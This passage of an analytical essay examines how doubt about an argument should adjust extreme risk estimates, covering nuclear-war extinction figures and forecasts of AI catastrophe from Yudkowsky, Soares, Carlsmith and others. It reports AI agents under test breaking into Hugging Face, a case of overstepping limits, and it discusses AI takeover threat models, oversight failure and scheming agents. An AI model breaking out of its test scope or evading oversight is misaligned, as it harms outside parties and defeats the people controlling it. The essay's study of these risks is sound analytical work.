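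Grilo also said that he meant the one in a million in his chain to cover unknown dangers, and would otherwise have chosen a much lower number. Correcting that step again for the same doubts would therefore count them twice. But Grilo based the number on the lifespan of mammals, not on how often analysts overlook something important. He then took a geometric mean with the estimate from past wars, which divided the result by 93 and removed most of any allowance he had made.

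Grilo also replied that unknown dangers should not move a best guess up or down, because we know nothing about them. This is true of a median, but uncertainty in both directions still raises the mean of a risk so close to zero. His own soot estimate shows this effect. Reisner's and Toon's figures are so far apart that he used a very wide distribution, and its mean of 2,420 tonnes per kiloton was higher than either figure. But he used a single number, not a distribution, for the chance of extinction after a famine.

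He added that, in his experience, estimates of extreme risks usually fall with further study, though he acknowledged in a note that this is weak evidence. If most of an average estimate comes from a one in 100 chance that the risk is high, further study will usually lower the average and occasionally raise it a great deal.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the yearly risk of extinction by nuclear war until 2050 at about 3.6 in a million. Grilo calculated that his model would have to miss 99.9998 percent of the risk for them to be right, which he would find very surprising. One reader disagreed, using the example of a program that should print random digits but prints 200 zeros in a row. A working program would do this once in 10²⁰⁰ runs, so nearly all the probability of seeing it comes from the chance of a bug. Likewise, when a model gives an extremely small risk, nearly all the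 actual risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong. This answers Grilo's reason for doubting the forecasters, though it doesn't show that they are right.

### The ten-metre human

Grilo thought his critics' reasoning would also allow absurd events. The human body is complicated, but the chance of someone naturally growing to ten metres, or taller than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, is still astronomically small.

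Linch agreed about the giants but said that we don't rule them out by fitting a curve to people's heights. Muscles could not hold up such a body, there would not be enough food for it, and a person who grew two feet every year for 120 years would reach only 240 feet. These reasons are largely independent, so if one were wrong, the others would still hold.

A curve alone would be much less reliable. Men are about 172 centimetres tall on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 centimetres. Under a normal distribution, only about one man in a billion billion would reach 242 centimetres. At least 33 people are recorded as having reached that height, some of them because of medical conditions that the curve leaves out. Grilo answered that he would have avoided this mistake by fitting his curve to the tallest people rather than to average ones. That is true for 242 centimetres, where there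 are data. But even with the older records, war killed only about 1 percent of humanity in the deadliest year, so to reach extinction his curves must extend to a death toll a hundred times larger, with no data in between.

The analogy therefore supports Grilo only if his reasons against extinction are as strong as the reasons against giants. Harvests in Australia and the wide spread of the human population are good reasons to expect survivors, but neither is a physical limit.

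### Other routes to extinction

A nuclear war could also contribute to extinction without starving everyone. It could destroy power grids and fuel supplies, disrupt world trade, or lead states to release biological weapons. Grilo thinks a global collapse is unlikely, because even a Russian first strike could destroy at most about 65,000 square kilometres, or 3.4 percent of the world's urban area. If civilisation did collapse, he expects it would almost certainly recover. The area destroyed is weak evidence that a collapse is unlikely, since a grid or a trading system can fail far from where the bombs fall.

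Grilo also complains that once researchers find a well-understood danger to be small, people who believe in a high risk move on to dangers that nobody understands. This is fair criticism of people who use vague dangers to keep a high estimate unchanged. But leaving such dangers out of r would set their probability to zero.

One critic agreed with Grilo that nuclear war is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. He was more worried that it would end international cooperation and leave a permanent dictatorship in control of the world. That would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction, so his concern is not an objection to Grilo's extinction figure. It does mean readers can't use that figure as an estimate of existential risk.

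Larger arsenals could also change the risk. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War. Grilo's simulation uses the 2023 total of 12,500, which may be reasonable until 2050 but is less so over a century.

### Ord's estimate and the tournament

In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, lead author of *Probing the Improbable*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at one in 1,000 over a century. The table compares this with Grilo's figure and with medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament, all converted to constant yearly rates.

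| Source | Event | Period | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo | Extinction | 2025–2050 | 1 in 169 billion |
| Superforecasters | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | To 2050 | 1 in 280,000 |
| Superforecasters | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | To 2100 | 1 in 105,000 |
| Nuclear experts | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | To 2100 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2021–2120 | 1 in 100,000 |

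Grilo elsewhere takes Ord's yearly figure to be 5 in a million, but one in 1,000 spread evenly over a century is 10 in a million. The superforecasters' median to 2050 is the closest match to Grilo's estimate, since it covers nearly the same years and almost the same event, but it is about 600,000 times higher. The forecasters disagreed, and 10 of the 161 who answered gave a probability of exactly zero.

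Ord's figure is about 1.7 million times Grilo's. Grilo's use of past wars accounts for a factor of 93. If Ord's risk came only from wars that cause a global food shortage, and these were as likely as Grilo thinks, the remaining factor of about 18,000 would come from the chance that such a war ends in catastrophe. Roughly one in 55 would have to end in existential catastrophe, compared with Grilo's one in a million for extinction. Some of that difference may be real, because Ord's figure also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

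Ord and the forecasters gave personal judgments that may already allow for error, so a reader has little reason to correct them again. Doubt about Grilo's argument doesn't prove those judgments right, either. If a reader gives that argument a 50 percent chance of being flawed, the overall risk of extinction reaches one in 100,000 per year only if r implies that about 3.6 percent of wars that cause a global food shortage would kill everyone. That percentage is 360 times the top of Oman's range.

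## How does it change figures that make AI catastrophe look almost certain?

Estimates that AI catastrophe is almost certain usually apply only if somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds one with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president.

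They attach no number to their claim. A web page for the book's readers, MIRI's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, says they did not intend the title to express "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him. But they call death "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival unless governments intervene. The stark wording is also meant to persuade. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, MIRI thinks the public may respond to a clear and unambivalent case, though Alexander accepts that they believe what they write.

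The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy does give numbers, of 99.9 percent and above. He argues that nobody could keep a superintelligence under control forever.

The unconditional probability of catastrophe from superintelligence depends partly on the chance that somebody builds one at all. If that chance is 60 percent this century, and catastrophe would follow with 99 percent probability, the risk from superintelligence this century is about 59 percent. Soares made a similar calculation in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a reply to a report by the analyst Joe Carlsmith that put the risk by 2070 at about 5 percent. Soares gave an 85 percent chance that powerful AI systems able to plan would be feasible by 2070. He then gave a 95 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to use, and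 a 95 percent chance that the dangerous ones would disempower humanity.

The product is 77 percent, or 90 percent if we assume that such systems arrive. Soares thought these figures were a bit too low, partly because they left out catastrophes that did not meet all three conditions. Most of the remaining chance of survival came from the possibility that powerful AI would arrive later. His figures are for an existential catastrophe, while the book predicts extinction.

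### The argument in five premises

The reasoning behind such claims has several steps. It concerns "STEM-level" AI, which can do science and engineering as well as skilled humans. Alignment means giving an AI goals that are compatible with human interests. In simplified form, the premises are:

1. Without a breakthrough in alignment, a STEM-level AI that understands its situation and does not value human survival will want to kill all humans if it can.
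2. Without such a breakthrough, STEM-level AIs will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, developers will make early STEM-level AIs capable enough to understand their situation and kill all humans.
4. If the first three premises hold and neither breakthrough is likely to come in time, early STEM-level AIs will very probably kill everyone.
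5. Neither breakthrough is likely to come in time.

The argument for the first premise is that people could interfere with almost any goal an AI might have, and that they use resources it could put toward that goal. An AI could therefore conclude that it would do better without people, even if it didn't hate anyone.

If a reader gives each of the five premises a 95 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 77 percent. For that chance to reach 99 percent, each premise would need a probability of about 99.8 percent. But a false premise does not guarantee survival. For example, an AI that valued human survival a little might still take over the world.

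### What would 99 percent require?

If q is the chance that the argument is flawed and r is the chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability of catastrophe can be at most 1 − q(1 − r). An overall figure of 99 percent therefore requires q(1 − r) to be at most 1 percent. If r is 10 percent, q can be at most about 1 percent, which is hard to achieve even in careful technical work. If r is 90 percent, q can be as high as 10 percent. Yampolskiy's figure of 99.9 percent requires q(1 − r) to be at most 0.1 percent, so even if r is 90 percent, the chance of a flaw can be at most 1 percent.

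The table gives the overall probability when the argument itself implies 99 percent.

| Chance of a flaw (q) | r = 10% | r = 50% | r = 80% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 72.3% | 84.3% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 74.5% | 89.5% | 94.5% |

With q at 30 percent, the estimated chance of catastrophe is about 72 percent if r is 10 percent and about 93 percent if r is 80 percent. Both are still very high, but in the first case the chance of avoiding catastrophe has risen from 1 in 100 to more than 1 in 4.

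### Reasons to expect a flaw

The error rates for published science are a poor guide to q for this kind of argument. The argument applies imprecise concepts over many steps, which is one reason to put q well above a few percent. A word such as "goal" or "planning" can fit an AI well enough in one step and badly in the next. A member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group that estimated the risk of nuclear war in 2022, made this objection to estimates such as an 80 percent chance of AI catastrophe by 2070. Much of the early work on AI risk was about idealised agents that maximise a goal, and it began before researchers built systems like today's. Some of its concerns may apply to current AI, but it is hard to tell which.

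The forecaster also distinguished eventual danger from near-term danger. If AI keeps improving without end, it may eventually become able to destroy humanity. That does not show that the first systems able to do science will be that dangerous, or that there will be no smaller accidents to learn from beforehand. The third premise is meant to close this gap, so the evidence for it deserves the closest scrutiny.

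Members of Samotsvety also worried about which arguments people find and spread. A small group of able people has spent many years developing the case for AI catastrophe, and no comparable group has spent as long on the case against. Suppose a hundred capable researchers hear the argument, ten find it convincing, and those ten make it their career. They will answer every common objection, while the other ninety work on something else. A newcomer will then find the believers better prepared, even if the argument is wrong. The forecasters compared this to arguing with religious apologists, who often have a reply to every objection a visitor can think of.

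This kind of selection also happens around true beliefs. Defenders of evolution, for example, have collected replies to creationist objections in much the same way. The imbalance therefore means we can infer less from the believers winning debates, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. Shariatmadari (2025), in the *Guardian*'s *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, points to a pressure in the other direction: everybody has a motive to disbelieve a prediction of their own death.

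Lawfare's review calls the 2025 book's central claim unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. If a reader gives the pessimistic answer to each question a 90 percent chance of being right, assuming the earlier pessimistic answers are right, the chance that all three are right is about 73 percent. A second reviewer, in *Book Review*, agrees that many more people should work on the problem but is also less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares.

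Shariatmadari recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The failed prediction is a reason to distrust his confidence, but it is weak evidence about AI. As Shariatmadari points out, someone who is overconfident and has predicted disaster many times can still be right.

Engineers look for flaws by writing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim, and then searching for reasons to reject it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an attempt to apply such a method to the book's argument. The researchers found deep uncertainty, because a superintelligence does not exist yet. They found the method easier to apply to an imaginary company whose AI coding agent schemes against it, since they could list most of the ways the agent might do harm. An argument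 about a machine that nobody has built is especially prone to errors of theory and model, which more careful logic cannot remove.

None of this gives an exact value for q, but 30 percent seems modest for a forecast that combines computer science, the goals of future machines and the behaviour of governments. With that q, an overall figure above 90 percent requires a high r.

### Many ways to fail

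Soares argues for a high r on the grounds that catastrophe doesn't require an unlikely series of events. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent because he thinks survival requires several things to go right: humanity needs a strategy for using AGI that prevents anyone from destroying the world with it, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that builds the AGI has to function well enough internally to use it safely. His figure does not include the further danger of deliberate misuse.

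If each requirement has a 50 percent chance of being met, given the earlier ones, humanity has a one in eight chance of meeting all three, so the risk is 87.5 percent. The risk rises to 90 percent if each chance is about 46 percent, and to 99 percent if each is about 22 percent. Someone can therefore be nearly certain of catastrophe without being nearly certain that any particular requirement will fail. This is why Soares objects when people describe his view as a bet on a long chain of events.

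MIRI's *Resources for Part II* makes a similar point about the story of extinction in the 2025 book. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a prediction, since even a few plausible choices make any one path improbable. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because "many paths lead to the same destination". Similarly, a chess player facing a far stronger opponent can predict that she will lose, but not which moves will beat her.

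If they are right, finding a mistake in one story of catastrophe should barely lower the estimated risk. The accelerator physicists relied on the same principle when they gave several arguments for safety. In both cases, having several arguments helps less if a single mistake could undermine them all.

### Do the routes share premises?

Many of the routes differ only in how an AI would defeat humanity. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) calls the claim that AI can quickly outperform humans "disjunctive", because any one of several advantages, such as greater speed or mathematical ability, could be enough. This is good support for the premise about capability, but it doesn't support the premise about goals, because a fast AI and a mathematically gifted one could both value human life.

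Soares's exchange with Carlsmith shows the same pattern. Carlsmith said that stories of takeover were harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or nearly unlimited hacking. Soares answered that any of several routes would do, including biotechnology, hacking computers, directly manipulating human minds, or using some physical effect we don't know about. But he also thought that the quality of an AI's thinking limits its ability to gain decisive power, rather than factories, materials or time for experiments. If that is false, most of these routes become harder at once. Carlsmith also gave some probability to the idea that treating AI systems as roughly rational agents pursuing goals is misguided. That mistake would affect almost every route.

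If every route to catastrophe depends on the same premise, the total risk cannot exceed the probability that the premise is true. Suppose a hostile and highly capable AI would have five ways to destroy humanity, each with an independent 60 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one would succeed is 99 percent. But if there is only an 80 percent chance that AI will be hostile and highly capable, the risk from these five routes is 79 percent. Five more routes would raise it to just under 80 percent.

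Some dangers do have different premises. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover. The accumulative kind could happen even if no AI wanted to kill anyone. AI could also allow a few people to seize lasting power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that the remedies may conflict. Fear of misuse or loss of control is a reason to restrict access to powerful AI, whereas fear of concentrated power is a reason to widen it. Dangers that call for opposite remedies probably don't share all their premises.

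These other routes are a reason to set r above zero, but many of them end in dictatorship or collapse rather than extinction. They raise r more for existential catastrophe than for extinction, so they cannot fully support a claim that everyone will die.

We can estimate r by considering how the main argument might fail. The figures below are only for illustration, with q at 30 percent.

| What turns out to be wrong | Share of q | Chance of catastrophe anyway |
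|---|---|---|
| AI never becomes powerful enough | 10 points | 2% |
| Alignment is easier than expected | 15 points | 20% |
| The argument has the mechanism wrong, but AI is just as dangerous | 5 points | 90% |

The weighted average gives an r of about 26 percent, which lowers a stated probability of 99 percent to an overall probability of 77 percent. To defend an r of 80 percent, someone would have to hold that most of the ways the main argument could be wrong still end in catastrophe. Catastrophe is still plausible if the argument is wrong about which weapon an AI would use, but much less plausible if it is wrong because AI stops improving.

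Soares also writes that "most of the outcome space" is ruin and that survival requires a narrow course. But counting outcomes does not by itself produce a probability. There are far more ways to arrange steel and concrete into a heap than into a bridge, but most bridge projects produce a bridge because engineers aim for one. The count also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If every number of survivors from zero to eight billion counted as one equally likely outcome, extinction would be almost impossible. So the narrowness of the course is a reason to expect ruin only if developers can't steer along it, and the premises about alignment have to establish that they can't.

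### Four layers of safety

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) ask how humanity could survive AI. They start with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises is false, and they describe four ways that could happen.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
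- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- Oversight: some AIs do have the goal of destroying us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They picture these as slices of Swiss cheese, a standard image in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and a disaster happens only if it gets through a hole in every slice. They calculate the risk by multiplying together the probabilities that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of the four layers has a 50 percent chance of working, the risk is 6.25 percent. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10 percent chance of working gets a risk of 66 percent, and an optimist who gives each a 90 percent chance gets a risk of one in 10,000.

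The philosophers consider the optimist's numbers unreasonable. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 percent must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 percent to keep the risk at or below 5 percent. They also think that focusing on survival puts the burden of proof on sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. But near certainty of disaster is at least as hard to defend under the model. For the risk to be 99 percent, each of the four layers could have, on average, only a 0.25 percent chance of working.

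Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their claim already assumes both plateaus have failed, because it is about a world where somebody builds a superintelligence. Alignment and oversight are then the only remaining ways to avoid catastrophe. A pessimist who gives each a 10 percent chance of working gets a risk of 81 percent. To reach 99 percent, the pessimist would have to give each a chance of only about 0.5 percent.

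The model differs so much from Soares's because it assumes one success is enough, while he thinks several things must all go right. The table compares the two assumptions for four factors, where each factor's chance of going right doesn't depend on the others.

| Chance that each factor goes right | Risk if any one is enough | Risk if all four are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.6% | 99.99% |
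| 50% | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 34.4% |

A reader who is completely unsure about all four factors, and so gives each a 50 percent chance, can therefore get a risk of 6 or 94 percent, depending on which assumption she makes. Both results also depend on the factors being independent. If a single cause, such as whether the leading developers are competent, decided all four together, the risk would be 50 percent under either assumption.

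Neither assumption is right for every part of the problem. A badly run company might manage alignment if it turned out to be easy, so Soares's requirements are not all equally necessary. If alignment turned out to be hard, even a well-run company with a good strategy might fail. Cappelen and colleagues may also count some partial successes as complete ones, such as a ban, which protects humanity only while it lasts.

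The philosophers consider a period of a few thousand years. They argue that people would have to keep detecting and disabling dangerous AIs throughout, although every safety method has limits and AI keeps becoming more powerful. As with nuclear war, even a small yearly risk builds up over such a long period unless it keeps falling fast enough. If oversight has a constant 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 years. The philosophers accept that AI could itself improve safety, but they expect dangerous periods whenever AI gains new abilities before people have methods to control them.

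"Destruction" in this model is also broader than extinction. It includes a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a world in which AI leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. A high figure from this model is therefore not the probability that everyone dies, let alone that everyone dies this century.

### When the layers depend on each other

In *What are the odds?* (2025), the philosopher Grossi accepts the formula but questions the numbers that go into it. During the Covid pandemic, closing a border did not affect whether people washed their hands, so these layers of protection worked independently. The layers of protection against AI are more closely connected. The best way to watch powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that other AI is aligned.

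Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats them as equally likely. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can still work, so he cuts oversight's chance of working from 50 to 25 percent. This raises the risk from 6.25 to 9.375 percent, an increase of 50 percent, though he gives it as roughly 33 percent. When he also separates out oversight that works by banning powerful AI, the risk rises to 10.4 percent.

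The point about dependence is sound, but the correction can count the dependence twice. Cappelen and colleagues already ask for the chance that oversight works *after* alignment has failed. A reader who accounted for that condition when she chose 50 percent has no reason to lower it again. The correction is for someone who chose 50 percent because she had no idea what the chance was, and Grossi admits that this way of choosing probabilities is controversial.

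Grossi also considers ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one unknown layer with a 50 percent chance of working halves the risk to 3.125 percent, and adding four lowers it to 0.39 percent. He concludes that we may be unable to give the overall risk either a number or a range. It seems safer to conclude only that 50 percent is a bad value for an unknown layer, since anyone could then make the risk as small as they liked by adding more layers. Unknown layers are still a problem for a claim that catastrophe is 99 percent likely, because even if every known layer were certain to fail, the claim would allow only a 1 percent chance that something unexpected saves us.

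Trying to survive in one way can also make another way less likely to work. Grossi describes a scenario in which a serious AI accident leads to a ban and research funding dries up. An AI slowly improves itself and becomes powerful anyway, and people have only outdated methods for controlling it. He compares this to nuclear power, where accidents slowed the development of safer reactors and left older ones in use. Multiplying the probabilities accounts for such effects only if each one is estimated given what people did to make the earlier layers work.

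### Evidence from the attack on Hugging Face

80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. That title reflects a common complaint that nothing we could observe before a catastrophe would count against the argument. Extinction can't serve as a test, but some of the premises are about how AI systems behave, which people can check sooner.

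In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is evidence that oversight can fail, because a test should not harm an outside company. It would also support part of the first premise if the agents broke in because that helped them reach an ordinary goal, but less so if they mistook the company for part of the test.

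The other premises remain largely untested. The attack is weak evidence about the second premise, because breaking into a company's computers does not show whether an AI values human survival. It is even weaker evidence about the third, because these agents were nowhere near able to destroy humanity.

How much the attack should change a reader's estimate depends on how much more likely it was if the argument for catastrophe is sound than if it is flawed. Suppose she had put q, the chance that the argument is flawed, at 30 percent, and thinks the attack was twice as likely if the argument is sound. Her q falls to about 18 percent. If the argument's stated probability of catastrophe is 99 percent and r, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is 10 percent, her overall probability rises from 72 to 83 percent. But many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction also expect badly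 supervised agents to cheat and break rules, so she may think the attack was equally likely either way. In that case, q should stay at 30 percent.

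## How does it change very low figures for AI catastrophe?

Low estimates of the risk from AI often come from dividing the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Carlsmith (2022), then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, did this with six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report, to which Soares replied with a figure of 77 percent, concerns AI systems that outperform humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

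Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. The table shows Carlsmith's probabilities from 2021 beside the medians from a group of superforecasters, who reviewed the report for the forecasting company Good Judgment. Carlsmith published their figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
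| By 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
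| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises and rounded the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 percent, apparently without publishing new figures for the premises. Both estimates are for existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction.

The two columns differ most on the fifth premise. Carlsmith thinks a system that seeks power may not get it. It would need money, computing power, automated factories or human helpers, and it would have trouble hiding large equipment from governments. He also expects that people could contain many early failures and respond to them with recalls, laws or bans. Accidents at nuclear power stations, for example, led the United States to use less nuclear power. But these responses could fail if AI improves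 too quickly, or if safe systems are so much weaker than risky ones that careful developers fall behind. A dangerous system might also behave well for years, until it had a good chance of gaining power.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and the product of their probabilities for these is twice his. For the last three, their product is 49 times smaller than his, with the fifth premise alone accounting for a factor of eight. The sixth premise is partly a question of ethics. Carlsmith thinks AI systems in control of the world are unlikely to create a good future, though someone might expect them to, for instance because all highly intelligent minds would come to share the same goals. If the superforecasters had also given the sixth premise 95 percent, their overall product would be 0.5 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

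### How the reviewers' figures compare

Open Philanthropy also asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities for its six steps. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model, multiplying each reviewer's probabilities together gives a median risk of 9.15 percent. A curve fitted to their answers implies that about a tenth of experts would put the risk above 17 percent and a twentieth above 27 percent. One reviewer multiplied his figures to get 30 percent, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35 to 40 percent. A few reviewers did not accept the six-step division and left some of the probabilities blank.

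When the superforecasters estimated the overall probability directly, their median was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. This difference does not show that they reasoned badly, because multiplying medians is an unreliable way to summarise a group's estimates. Suppose Ann gives two steps 100 and 10 percent, Ben gives them 10 and 100 percent, and Cara gives them 10 and 10 percent. Ann and Ben each get a product of 10 percent and Cara gets 1 percent, so the median product is 10 percent. But the median for each step is 10 percent, so the product of the medians is 1 percent.

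Their 1 percent also covers only the period up to 2070. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6 percent chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4 percent risk of such a catastrophe by 2200 from AGI that arrives by 2070.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response to the superforecasters. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he did not know how far to trust them on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does, so a reader who averages his figure with the superforecasters' may count their opinion twice.

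### The multiple stage fallacy

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their six probabilities gave a different figure from a direct estimate. The question was about the multiple stage fallacy, the mistake of breaking an event into many steps, multiplying their probabilities, and accepting the small result without noticing that the method lowered it.

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes three ways that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can give too low a figure. People may judge each step by what they believe now, rather than by what they would believe if all the earlier steps had happened. They may overlook other ways to reach the outcome. And they tend to avoid probabilities close to 100 percent, so adding nearly certain steps lowers the product more than it should.

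His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, gave each a 50 percent chance, and put the overall chance at 2 percent. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74 percent. Trump's early victories were evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities from the start. The nomination alone does not prove that 2 percent was wrong, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen.

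Someone who knows nothing about AI can get a similar figure for AI catastrophe. If she picks a random number between 10 and 90 percent for each of Carlsmith's six premises, the product will average about 1.6 percent. To get a product above 50 percent, she would have to average about 89 percent per premise, which many people would think overconfident.

Several readers of Yudkowsky disliked the word "fallacy". Multiplying is correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, and one reader who had taken part in a forecasting project recalled that its best forecasters multiplied probabilities all the time. The label can also be an excuse not to look for the actual error. Yudkowsky used it to dismiss another writer's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing bodies for later revival, would work, and readers complained that he had not shown which probabilities were wrong.

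The opposite mistake is to list many routes to catastrophe and give each a modest probability, which can make almost any disaster look likely. A reader therefore has to check each step. For Carlsmith's fifth premise, that means imagining a world in which power-seeking AI has already done great damage. That world may have more capable AI or weaker governments than the reader expects, which might justify raising Carlsmith's 40 percent to 60 percent. The product of all his premises' probabilities would then be 7.7 percent. But people in that world would also have had a serious warning, which is a reason to choose a lower figure for the premise.

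### Routes that the six premises leave out

The product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises covers only catastrophes in which all six are true. When Carlsmith published his draft, a reader objected that his 5 percent estimate meant 95 percent confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070. Carlsmith said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for cases in which AI seeks power but one of his premises is false.

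He thought the last three premises would hold in practically any such case, so the exceptions would mostly involve the second and third. For instance, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong economic incentive, or a developer might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to use. He doubted that such cases made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10 percent rather than 6 or 7.

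One reviewer thought the premises focus attention on one system or group of systems, although humanity is safe only if no developer anywhere releases a system that takes over. If ten developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40 percent. The reviewer preferred to ask how likely we are to reach a stable state in which nobody will release one. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters. But he considered the reviewer's broader goal of a future that fulfils humanity's potential too wide for his report, because it would bring in misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

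Soares's argument that there are many ways to fail generalizes this objection. It is a reason to set r well above zero, though it does not make every low product wrong.

### What the chance of a flaw adds

Yudkowsky and Soares assert their premises, so a false premise is a flaw in their argument. Carlsmith's estimate already allows for false premises, since his 5 percent includes a 35 percent chance that nobody will be able to build the systems by 2070. For his estimate, the chance of a flaw, q, is therefore the chance that the calculation itself is misleading, for example because it leaves out an important route to catastrophe or uses a concept that does not fit real AI. One superforecaster gave two forecasts because "strategic awareness", a property in Carlsmith's first premise, could mean two things.

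Suppose a reader sets q at 20 percent and r at 10 percent. A stated probability of 5 percent then becomes

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%.

A stated probability of one in a million becomes about 2 percent, which is 20,000 times as high. The table also shows the results for a lower r.

| Stated probability | Overall, r = 1% | Overall, r = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.2% (product of the superforecasters' medians) | 0.36% | 2.2% |
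| 1% (their direct estimate) | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 5% (Carlsmith, 2021) | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| 30% (one reviewer) | 24.2% | 26.0% |

For Carlsmith's 5 percent, the correction is small and could raise or lower the estimate. It may also be unnecessary, because his probabilities are personal judgments that could already include some doubt about his method. He treated them as tentative and gave a range of 0.1 to 40 percent for the overall risk. For an estimate of one in a million, almost all of the corrected figure comes from the flaw term, as it did for the accelerators.

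Surveys provide some evidence about r, but they don't settle it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers running from 0 to 70 percent. The question had no deadline, so these figures aren't directly comparable with estimates for 2070.

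Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. This agreement is not good evidence that r is 10 percent, because the models learned from much the same text, including published surveys of experts, and their answers are therefore far from independent. Almost a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

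### How "Dissolving AI Risk" reaches 1.6 percent

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, reached a low estimate from fairly high probabilities. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probabilities of six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI already existed and setting no deadline. The average probabilities ranged from 57 percent, for AI disempowering humanity, to 97.2 percent, for strong incentives to build it. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7 percent.

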